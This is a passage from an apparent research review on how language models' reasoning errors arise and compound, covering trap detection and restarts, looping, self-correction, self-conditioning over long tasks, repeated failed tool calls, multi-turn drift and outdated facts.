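Chen and colleagues chose hard problems, keeping only those that at least one of the four models got wrong. The judge's task was easier than its labels imply, because it had the correct answer and was instructed to identify exactly one trap, although it could report none. A judge that knows a trace went wrong and looks for the earliest serious mistake will usually find something. Two people reviewed 100 of its labels, with 93% agreement, but they checked the judge's choices rather than marking the traces from scratch.

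A more basic limitation is that 89% is the share of failures that contain a trap, whereas judging whether models can recover requires the share of traps that lead to failure. The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of this for its easiest problems, the 200 that exactly three of the four models solved. The final dataset contains 591 traces for these problems, and the judge found a trap in 313 of them. Each problem had only one wrong trace, so at most 200 of the 313 failed, and at least 113, or 36%, reached the right answer after a wrong commitment.

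Those are successful escapes, at least by the judge's labels, because the researchers had already removed 406 traces in which an uncorrected trap led to a correct answer. That number suggests that the judge sometimes marked a harmless step as a trap. The researchers also removed 343 traces in which the model corrected the trap but still answered wrongly, and 270 wrong answers with no trap. This is a reasonable way to clean data for training a detector, but it removes many of the cases that fit the theory worst.

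Measuring recovery only in failed traces also biases the result downwards. Suppose 100 traces contain a mild false step, from which 80% of continuations recover, and another 100 contain a severe one, from which 5% recover. The average recovery rate is 42.5%. But if researchers complete each trace once and keep only the failures, they will have about 20 mild cases and 95 severe ones, and new continuations from these false steps will recover only 18% of the time on average.

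The comparison of cutting points also lacks a fresh start from the question alone, so it's hard to tell whether cutting before the trap preserves useful work or simply removes more bad text. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) uses a fresh start as its reference and needs no judge to find the trap. It cuts failed traces from Qwen3-4B, another small open model, at ten evenly spaced points and samples 16 continuations from each. In the traces it shows, the success rate was often high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. This supports the idea that at least some failures have a branching point after which recovery becomes difficult.

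### Detecting a trap and restarting

If traps are real, cutting them out should improve accuracy on new problems whose answers are unknown. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to read a partial trace, locate the trap and predict the escape probability. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trapped trace above a randomly chosen untrapped one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC exceeded 0.7 when the detector had seen only the first 20% of a trace, and levelled off once it had seen around 40–60%.

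Finding the right segment was harder. In traces where the detector found a trap, it chose the exact segment 29% of the time and came within three segments 55% of the time. It chose the exact segment 62% of the time when the trap was at most one segment before the end of the text given to the detector, but under 10% of the time when the trap was more than 20 segments back. The detector also missed more traps in traces from stronger models, catching 99% in those from the 4B model but only 56% in those from GPT-OSS-120B.

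The restart method uses both predictions. If the predicted escape probability is at least 0.6, the program leaves the trace unchanged. Below that, it cuts the trace before the trap and samples a new continuation. At 0.1 or below, it also raises the temperature or adds a short instruction to rethink the problem from scratch. The table compares the method's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems with the average of four ordinary attempts and with a method in which a separate scoring model picks the best of four.

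| Model | Ordinary attempts | Best of four by score | Restart method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

The 8B model gained 4.6 points over ordinary attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 1.4. The judge found traps in 80% of the larger model's failures, so a lack of traps doesn't explain the loss. The detector missed nearly half of these traps, and a mistaken restart can discard good work. Chen and colleagues explain the loss in much the same way.

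The gains are also less impressive than they look. The restart method used 31% more tokens than the ordinary attempts, and averaging four attempts takes no advantage of having four. For GPT-OSS-20B, cutting at an arbitrary fixed point gave 72.6–73.1% on four of the five problem sets, compared with 73.9% for the full method and about 71.5% for ordinary attempts. Much of the model's gain therefore came from restarting at all, and less from choosing where to cut. Restarting at every detected trap lowered the model's accuracy to 69.1%, which was worse than not restarting.

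### When a model commits to an answer

A wrong step can appear in a model's reasoning long before it determines the answer. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, measured how the final answer becomes fixed, using puzzles in which five items each take a different value and a list of exclusions leaves more than one correct solution. For each model, they took one valid response to each of 24 puzzles, cut its reasoning at every tenth of its length and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They defined commitment as the share of continuations that reached the same solution as the original response.

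On puzzles with four solutions, median commitment reached 90% after 40% of the reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B, 50% in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 80% in GPT-OSS-20B. With six solutions, it reached 90% after 70%, 70% and 80% of the reasoning, respectively. The largest identifiable increase came when a model first tried out a value ("Suppose E4 = V2"). Around that point, commitment rose by 44 points in Qwen3-1.7B, 18 in Olmo and 11 in GPT-OSS-20B. Even a tentative suggestion can therefore influence the answer, but commitment built up through much of the reasoning.

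This analysis was small and exploratory. Every response in it was correct, so the models had no reason to change course, and the results are most useful as a baseline. Even a sound reasoning trace becomes hard to redirect as it nears its end, so low variety among late continuations isn't evidence that a model is trapped. The important test is whether the model can still change course when its current answer is wrong.

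Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, gave multiple-choice questions about pictures to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes images as well as text. For each wrong answer, they measured how strongly the model favoured each option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option took the lead by the midpoint and kept it. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning (0.285 to 0.268), but the wrong one had overtaken it a quarter of the way through.

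Some of those early commitments may not come from reasoning, because the count includes cases where the wrong option led from the start. In the other two-thirds of errors, the wrong option took a lasting lead only in the second half. This is compatible with 44.4% of traps beginning in the first fifth, because one study measures when the false step occurs and the other measures when the wrong option takes a lasting lead.

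Pan and colleagues also found that the image kept supporting the correct option after the written reasoning had begun to favor a wrong one. By the end of the reasoning, the original image raised the correct option's share by 0.074 and the wrong option's by only 0.015, compared with blank, blurred or unrelated images. The researchers then left the reasoning unchanged but shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image as it wrote the answer. This corrected 7–18% of the 7B model's errors, depending on the test, and made 1–3% of its correct answers wrong. In the corrected cases, the model still had the information it needed, but its own text had outweighed it.

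### Endless loops

A model can also get stuck by repeating itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%.

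Both had learned to reason by distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on traces written by a larger "teacher". Another student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped 30% of the time, compared with only 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning, which supports the engineering explanation.

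They show how this can happen with a simple calculation. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to imitate because it always looks the same. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps it is. Training then leads it to spread the 0.7 evenly, so that

P(go back) = 0.3 and P(each possible step) = 0.7/n.

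With n = 5, each step has a probability of 0.14. Going back is now the most probable action, so at temperature zero the student always goes back, although its teacher would have moved forward.

The researchers trained a small transformer on mazes built this way, with five paths leading from a junction. At temperature zero, it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, while a random choice would have succeeded 20% of the time. A higher temperature ended most of the loops but did not correct the model's wrong probabilities. Even after training on traces that also explored other paths, the model needed 67 tokens on average at temperature one, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

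Loops also appeared when there was nothing hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the training traces consisted of random choices among the five paths, ending when one reached the goal. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the paths, but the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next, so at temperature zero it kept choosing the same dead ends. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped on a real problem about divisibility by 22. It abandoned its reasoning several times after reaching a contradiction, but made the same mistake each time it started again.

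In another case, Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's text from just before its final loop and gave it to its teacher, QwQ-32B. The teacher, also at temperature zero, continued without looping and made substantial progress. This is only one example, but it shows that a context that leads one model to loop need not do the same to a stronger one. Once a loop has begun, repetition makes further repetition more likely, which is part of the wider question of whether past errors make new ones more likely.

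### Switching too soon

The opposite failure is to drop a promising approach before working it out. Wang and colleagues named this "underthinking" in January 2025. An underthinking model may have the right idea early and still fail because it keeps switching to new ideas without finishing any of them.

It is hard to decide how long a system should pursue an approach before abandoning it. Suppose, for example, that a system can take at most 100 steps, each approach it tries has a 30% chance of being right, and a right approach takes 40 steps to produce an answer.

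- If the system switches every 20 steps, it never finishes and always fails.
- If it switches every 40 steps, it can complete two approaches and succeeds 51% of the time.
- If it never switches, it succeeds 30% of the time.

Now suppose a right approach takes 80 steps. Switching every 40 steps always fails, while never switching still succeeds 30% of the time. The best rule depends on how long a right approach takes, which the system doesn't know in advance.

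A developer might discourage underthinking by lowering the probability of words such as "alternatively" or "wait". That would help a system that switches every 20 steps, but it would make the geometry model less likely to reconsider its circle. Encouraging models to reconsider has the opposite risk. The maze model was already reconsidering too often, and more encouragement would have made it return to the start even more.

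Adding randomness involves a similar trade-off. It got the maze models out of their loops, but when Hou and Tang raised the sampling temperature by 0.5, the share of valid answers to their puzzles fell by 87 percentage points in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 91 in GPT-OSS-20B. The share didn't change in Qwen3-1.7B, which started from a lower temperature.

A better rule would depend on what the model has already tried. Pipis and colleagues changed the training traces for their second maze to slightly favour unvisited paths. At temperature zero, the model then solved every maze without repeating a path. Tracking visited paths is easy in a maze because each path has a label. In ordinary reasoning, a model can return to the same idea in different words, so it would have to recognise the repetition. It would also need evidence that the idea was wrong rather than unfinished.

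### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) examined models that were asked to review their own answers. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, these reviews did not work reliably without outside feedback. The result predates today's reasoning models, which often reconsider a step midway through an answer without being asked.

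*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures that later behaviour. After researchers planted an error, 27% of the continuations explicitly corrected it, according to a model acting as judge. Others reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the total recovery rate was higher. But a planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, because a model has usually assigned a high probability to its own false assumptions.

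To correct itself, a model must notice an error and then repair it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tries to separate these two steps in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, using over 27,000 altered continuations, and concludes that noticing is the main obstacle. The models seldom flagged their errors unaided, but they tended to leave the wrong path when the researchers inserted an expression of low confidence, given as a percentage. Repair was also unreliable, since the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. These models are small or mid-sized and lack the long reasoning training of current systems, so the result may not carry over.

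Prompting a stronger model to reason better has not helped much. Maniparambil and colleagues tried 11 prompts on DeepSeek V3.2, including instructions to plan and worked examples of recovering from a mistake. None significantly improved its accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles, and most lowered it. Giving it tools that tracked the board and reported the remaining constraints raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, a difference of only five puzzles out of 50. This small gain is consistent with the missing-observer explanation, because the tools supplied reliable information about the state of the puzzle.

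Hou and Tang found a similar contrast between instructions and information. Telling models to choose a solution at random barely changed the variety of their answers on the abstract puzzles, but presenting the same puzzle with shuffled labels and facts increased variety by 28–39 points. When an added clue ruled out all but one solution, the models found that solution 95–100% of the time on average, even if they rarely chose it without the clue. A model that habitually gives one answer can therefore still be able to reach others. However, the puzzles were small, and models don't usually get as much help as a clue that excludes the wrong answers.

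Training offers another route. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a model on correct continuations of traces that have already gone wrong. If x is the problem, y the erroneous beginning and z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>m</sub> the tokens of the correct continuation, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ<sub>j</sub> log P<sub>θ</sub>(z<sub>j</sub> | x, y, z<sub>&lt;j</sub>).

The sum covers only the continuation, so the model sees the erroneous text but receives no reward for producing it. This addresses exposure bias. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) makes the process more explicit by training a model to write a step that flags an error, then a corrected version of the faulty step.

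Both methods are based on the engineering explanation, which says that ordinary training neglects the skill of recovery. They would support this explanation only if they made the model more likely to abandon a wrong line of reasoning without also making it abandon correct work more often.

### A test for frontier models

None of the experiments described here tested whether the strongest models of 2026 can recover from a wrong line of reasoning. The most capable models whose reasoning the researchers cut or altered were GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. A frontier model will probably make such mistakes less often, but that wouldn't show that it recovers well when it does make them.

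A decisive experiment would use problems that the model solves in about half of its fresh attempts, which rules out ignorance. A program would locate the first false step, as is possible in formal proofs and some puzzles, so that no judge needed to see the answer. Researchers would keep every trace with a false step, including those that ended well, and sample continuations from just before and just after it. If V<sub>before</sub> and V<sub>after</sub> are the success rates, the damage done by the step is

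D = 1 − V<sub>after</sub> / V<sub>before</sub>.

The table of cutting points gives D = 62% for GPT-OSS-20B, subject to the selection problems already described. If D fell close to zero in frontier models, including on long problems, the built-in explanation would be hard to defend. If D stayed high from one generation to the next while V<sub>before</sub> kept rising, the engineering explanation would be doubtful, because better training would be preventing errors without teaching models to recover from them.

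To test the missing-observer explanation, the researchers could add a message stating only that the reasoning contains an error. A sharp fall in D would mean that the model could correct the error but could not detect it unprompted. They would also have to add the message to traces with no errors, to measure how much correct work it causes the model to discard.

Outside researchers can't easily run this experiment, because it requires a model to continue from an edited reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues list hidden reasoning and restricted access among the limits of their method. For most frontier models, the developers, or evaluators with special access, would have to run it.

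## Whether past errors breed new ones over many steps

A mistake early in a long task or conversation stays in the model's context. It can make later results wrong even if the model does every later step correctly, just as a wrong subtotal makes the total on a bill wrong. It can also make the model more likely to make new mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. Self-conditioning raises the rate of new errors as the task goes on, while merely carrying a wrong result forward does not.

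### The running-sum experiment

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running sum.

Their main measure, turn accuracy, counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. Suppose "river" is worth 14 and "stone" is worth −6. A model that writes 13 after "river" and 7 after "stone" has made only one error, because 13 − 6 is 7. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new errors, not just carrying old ones forward.

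The researchers tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, all answering without intermediate reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The horizon formula gives 69 turns for a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, but turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

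Longer context alone could have caused this decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

Larger models overcame only the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, open models with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains. This helps when the examples are correct, but it can lead a model to produce more wrong sums when the history is full of them.

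### Why reasoning models were spared

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning, in which past errors make new ones more likely. The Qwen3 reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which may have made them aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Their earlier reasoning was also absent from the context on each new turn.

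Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning traces and found that the models did not refer back to their previous answers. The models may therefore have escaped their earlier errors by ignoring them, without recognising them as errors. This is possible in the running-sum task because all the words are still in the conversation, so a model can calculate the sum again. Ignoring earlier output is harder when that output is a half-finished program that the model has to extend.

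Prompting models to check themselves worked less well. When told to recheck the previous sum before each new turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed more steeply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

A shorter context helped more. The researchers kept only the most recent turns, and Gemma3-12B became more accurate the fewer they kept. But this works because each sum depends only on the previous sum and the new word. An assistant that kept only the last few messages would lose a restriction the user stated at the beginning.

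### Errors that persist without spreading

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separately measured several skills that a single accuracy figure combines. Serval gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B, without reasoning. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code in capitals and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of processing the record. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

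Whether errors became more frequent depended on the skill. The count was right at all 8,000 steps on each machine. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step on one machine, with no clear rise. But the chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Many of the late errors were false alarms, in which the model called a new code a duplicate. This happened once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

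Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain all of this rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error, the rate on the same machine still rose from 0.11% to 1.3%. He made this check after seeing the data, and it includes only five late errors per machine. Even so, it suggests that the error rate can grow because there is more to remember. Researchers who measured only the decline, without planting errors as Sinha and colleagues did, could mistake this effect for self-conditioning.

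Serval also planted an error in the count by adding 10 to it. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting upward from the wrong number and never corrected it. Turn accuracy would count each later step as correct, because the model still added 1 each time, so the original error persisted without producing new ones. When a program supplied the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

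This remedy worked because it supplied the right information, whereas other additions to the context did harm. Placing a block of irrelevant text before each record eventually caused counting errors in every run. In a shorter, 200-step version of this test, the irrelevant text caused errors in 15 of 20 runs. No runs had errors when the true count was added, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Only four of the 15 runs that received one stayed correct from then on. The reminders came from a program that knew the answer, and many real tasks lack such an outside signal.

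Persistent errors are common in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on long data analyses and attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. The largest group was steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong earlier result. To repair these steps, a model would have to find and replace that result, because making fewer new errors would not correct it.

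### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents often repeat an action that has already failed. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

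Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied the mechanism in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. When an agent calls a calendar tool with a date in the wrong format, for example, the software around the model normally adds the failed call and the error message to the context so the model can learn from them. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write exactly the same call before and after this addition.

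The record of the failure made every model more likely to repeat the failed call. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always chose the most probable token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none.

There are two possible reasons: the model may misunderstand the error message, or it may tend to copy any text already in its context. Gumaan separated them by replacing the error message with a neutral one that said only that the system had recorded the call. If a is the failed call and C the context before it, then

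copying effect = log P(a | C, a, neutral message) − log P(a | C)

message effect = log P(a | C, a, error message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral message).

The copying effect and the message effect add up to the total change. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, they were 11.67 and 2.24, for a total of 13.91 (in natural logarithms). The error message slightly encouraged repetition, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. It should have strongly discouraged repetition. In a second set of tasks, where models repaired short programs, error messages did slightly discourage repetition, but the copying effect was much larger. Overall, copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

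This explains why rewording the error message barely changed the probabilities, while replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks freely under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Usual record of the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
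| Usual record, plus an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 33% | 16% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% |
| Usual record, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |
| Description, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% |

The block on exact repeats made the last token of a failed call unavailable whenever the model was about to complete that call. Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option, because the model always chose the most probable token and so wrote the same call again when it saw the same context. Random sampling would have weakened this effect, which is one reason deleting text can work better in the restart method for reasoning traces.

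None of the arrangements that targeted copying helped the model solve more tasks. Only the instruction did, with four more of the 24 tasks solved, but its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. A model that stops repeating itself must still choose a useful next action, and about 18% of this model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a call.

Within each model family, larger models copied less, although they were no better at using the error message. Gumaan fitted a line through the six models and found that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. He rightly doesn't treat the result as a forecast. Frontier agents may not have this problem to the same degree.

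### Wrong turns in conversation

People often give an assistant its instructions piece by piece. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into fragments, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that responds before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours. The right answer is five, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

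The experiment tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task. Average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the fragments. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task grew much wider. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions and rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. They conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

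Their comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the model's earlier replies, because spreading information over several messages may also make a task harder. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. All five did worse when they received the information in fragments, losing between 13.7 points (Luna) and 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B). The problem has therefore persisted in some commercial models of 2026, although the experiment did not include the strongest ones.

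Li and colleagues then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15%). The success rate rose from 69% to 75%. Some of the changes in both directions probably came from ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers observed even at temperature zero.

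Repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original length gave almost the same gain, so the benefit came from removing the replies' content, not from shortening the context. But across all models and tasks, erasing the replies raised scores by only 2.7 points on average, while splitting the instructions had lowered them by about 19. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to software tools but fell by 13 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier replies contained useful code. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, lost 15 points overall.

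Trimming context therefore has to be selective. When Li and colleagues erased one reply at a time from conversations that had gone badly, 32% of the erasures improved the result, 11% worsened it and the rest changed nothing. A reply's position poorly predicted whether it was harmful. The researchers could identify the harmful replies only by rerunning each conversation and scoring the result against a known answer, which an assistant in actual use doesn't have.

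*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation for the remaining loss: a gap between what users express and what models understand. It reports that performance improved significantly when a second component rewrote ambiguous messages as explicit instructions. That explanation fits the small gain from erasing replies, since an assistant can misread a vague request even if it made no earlier mistakes.

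### Fixing on a candidate too early

Reasoning before answering does not prevent every kind of error. In *Query Your Way Out*, Cheng, Yang and Xu (2026) asked models to identify 960 specialised concepts, such as a rare disease, by posing up to 15 multiple-choice questions about each. Another model with the relevant Wikipedia article told them which options were right. The best model, GPT-5, identified 33.4% of the concepts.

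The open reasoning models did worse than similar models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 7.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 16.4%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 6.6% and the non-reasoning version 12.6%. Cheng and colleagues read the reasoning traces and found that these models often settled on a few specific candidates at the start, then asked questions to confirm them. DeepSeek-R1 made about five wrong final guesses per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for GPT-5.

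Guessing candidates one at a time is a bad strategy even if every answer is reliable. With 64 equally likely candidates, six questions that each rule out half of those left will identify the right one, whereas six individual guesses will include it only 9% of the time. Early candidates can do harm even if they don't raise the error rate on each question, because they lead the model to ask questions that reveal little.

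The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for self-conditioning, because Cheng and colleagues did not test the effect of adding or removing early candidates. The ordinary and reasoning versions also differ in their training, and the best performer, GPT-5, is a reasoning model, so reasoning itself is unlikely to be the cause. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What remains of the compounding argument

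For models that answer without reasoning, the running-sum results are worse than LeCun's assumption of independent errors implies, because each error makes others more likely, and making the model larger does not prevent this. The Qwen3 reasoning models also write one token at a time, but planted errors did not affect them, which is evidence against the view that the problem is built into this way of generating text. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as an observation about current models, not an inherent property of transformers.

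It's unclear whether this protection extends to harder work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the models to correct.

The strongest models still decline on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on writing code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. At 13 steps, Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, as did Fable when it ran inside Anthropic's coding tool. But a constant loss of 13% per step would produce the same fall over twelve steps, so these results are not evidence of self-conditioning. Astra declined least when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, which suggests the surrounding software matters too.

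A decisive test would measure c, the strength of self-conditioning in the recurrence given earlier, in a frontier reasoning model. The task should require the model to build on its earlier output, so that it can't simply ignore its history. Researchers would compare histories of equal length with no errors and with m errors, and place those errors where they don't affect the correct result of the next step. Any extra failures would then be new ones. If q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>m</sub> are the two failure rates,

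c ≈ (q<sub>m</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>) / m.

For example, if the model fails 1% of the time with a clean history and 3% with 20 errors in it, c is 0.001. The recurrence then gives a failure rate of 1.1% at step 100 and 2.7% at step 1,000. A history with many planted errors can therefore reveal an effect that is small in short tasks but large in long ones. The planted errors should come from the model's own failed runs, since artificial ones may be easier to notice or ignore.

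Outside researchers could run this test on many commercial models because it requires editing only the visible replies, as Li and colleagues did, and not the hidden reasoning. If c were close to zero even when the model had to use its earlier work, long tasks would still fail through ordinary slips and carried errors, but LeCun's argument could no longer include the claim that each error makes the next more likely. If c stayed well above zero from one generation of reasoning models to the next, that would be the best evidence so far for the built-in explanation.

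## How outdated facts and assumptions survive newer evidence

The errors that spread through long tasks were wrong from the start. A stale fact was once right, and it may have good sources and agree with everything else in the context, so a search for contradictions can easily miss it. Such facts reach an answer in four ways:

- Training fixes a fact in the weights, and the training data stop before the fact changes or contain little about the change.
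- A search returns an old document, because an outdated guideline matches the question about as well as its replacement does.
- An agent's memory keeps an old entry beside the new one, or in place of it. (A stored skill can go out of date in the same way.)
- A premise changes while the model is reasoning, and the correction arrives in a context already full of work that assumes the old premise.

### What the weights retain

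Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models without documents, and all of them did worse on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97% on the long-settled reversals and 61% on the recent ones, GPT-4o scored 100% and 76%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% and 90%. This gap nearly disappeared when six open models were given a current document and told to follow it. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 35 of its 36 errors, Llama-3.1-70B corrected all 23 of its errors, and none of the six changed a right answer to a wrong one.

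Habits of interpretation are harder to displace than single facts. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed 14 models the final boards of four games, including Tic-Tac-Toe and Reversi, and asked who had won or lost. There were no draws, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Half the prompts reversed the usual rule, so that in Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, a player with three in a row lost. Alam calls keeping to the familiar meaning when the prompt specifies another "semantic fixation".

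Average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved, from 66.8% to 71.7%.

An average near 50% could mean that the reversal confused the models or that they often applied the old rule. A rough calculation helps to separate these. If a model judges the board correctly with probability p, and applies the familiar rule to a share f of the reversed questions, its accuracy on them is

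A = (1−f)p + f(1−p), which gives f = (p − A) / (2p − 1).

If p is the accuracy on ordinary questions, f is about 15% for GPT-5.2. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 63.3% on ordinary questions and 34.1% on reversed ones, which gives an f of 110%. A share can't exceed 100%, and the formula assumes that reversing a rule adds no other difficulty. Still, a score so far below chance suggests that this model almost always used the familiar rule.

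The wording of the question had a large effect. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words KAP and POM, the gap between the two sets of rules shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, the gap grew back to 12.7. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy under both sets of rules but left a gap of 10.9 points. Adding the invented words reduced that gap to 0.7. The models could therefore follow the reversed rule, at least when the prompt avoided words tied to the usual one. Training on one version of the rules made models worse at the other, while training on both improved both, as the engineering explanation predicts.

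### Outdated documents

When a model defers to the documents it is given, current ones can correct it, but outdated ones can mislead it. Ahmed and colleagues told four open models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Outdated documents then overturned 17% to 91% of the answers the models had got right without them. Llama-3.1-70B produced both extremes, 91% in medicine and 17% in software, so neither size nor general ability explains the difference. GPT-5.5 lost most of its right answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 18 in software.

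Part of this effect comes from the models following instructions, because the prompt falsely labelled the old document "most current" and told the model to prefer it. In a fairer test that gave only the document's year and no instruction to prefer it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still lost about a third of their correct medical answers. Each document was also just a single recommendation from an official source. A full guideline might contain more signs of its age, or more arguments for the old advice.

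### Why a date is often not enough

The same document can be right for one question and stale for another. Suppose a 2015 guideline was replaced in 2020. It still gives the right answer to a question about practice in 2018, but not to one about 2023. Ahmed and colleagues built 50 pairs of this kind, in which the document and the question stayed the same and only the date of the question changed. They measured how far each model changed its answer with

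G = P(old answer | document still valid) − P(old answer | document superseded).

A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

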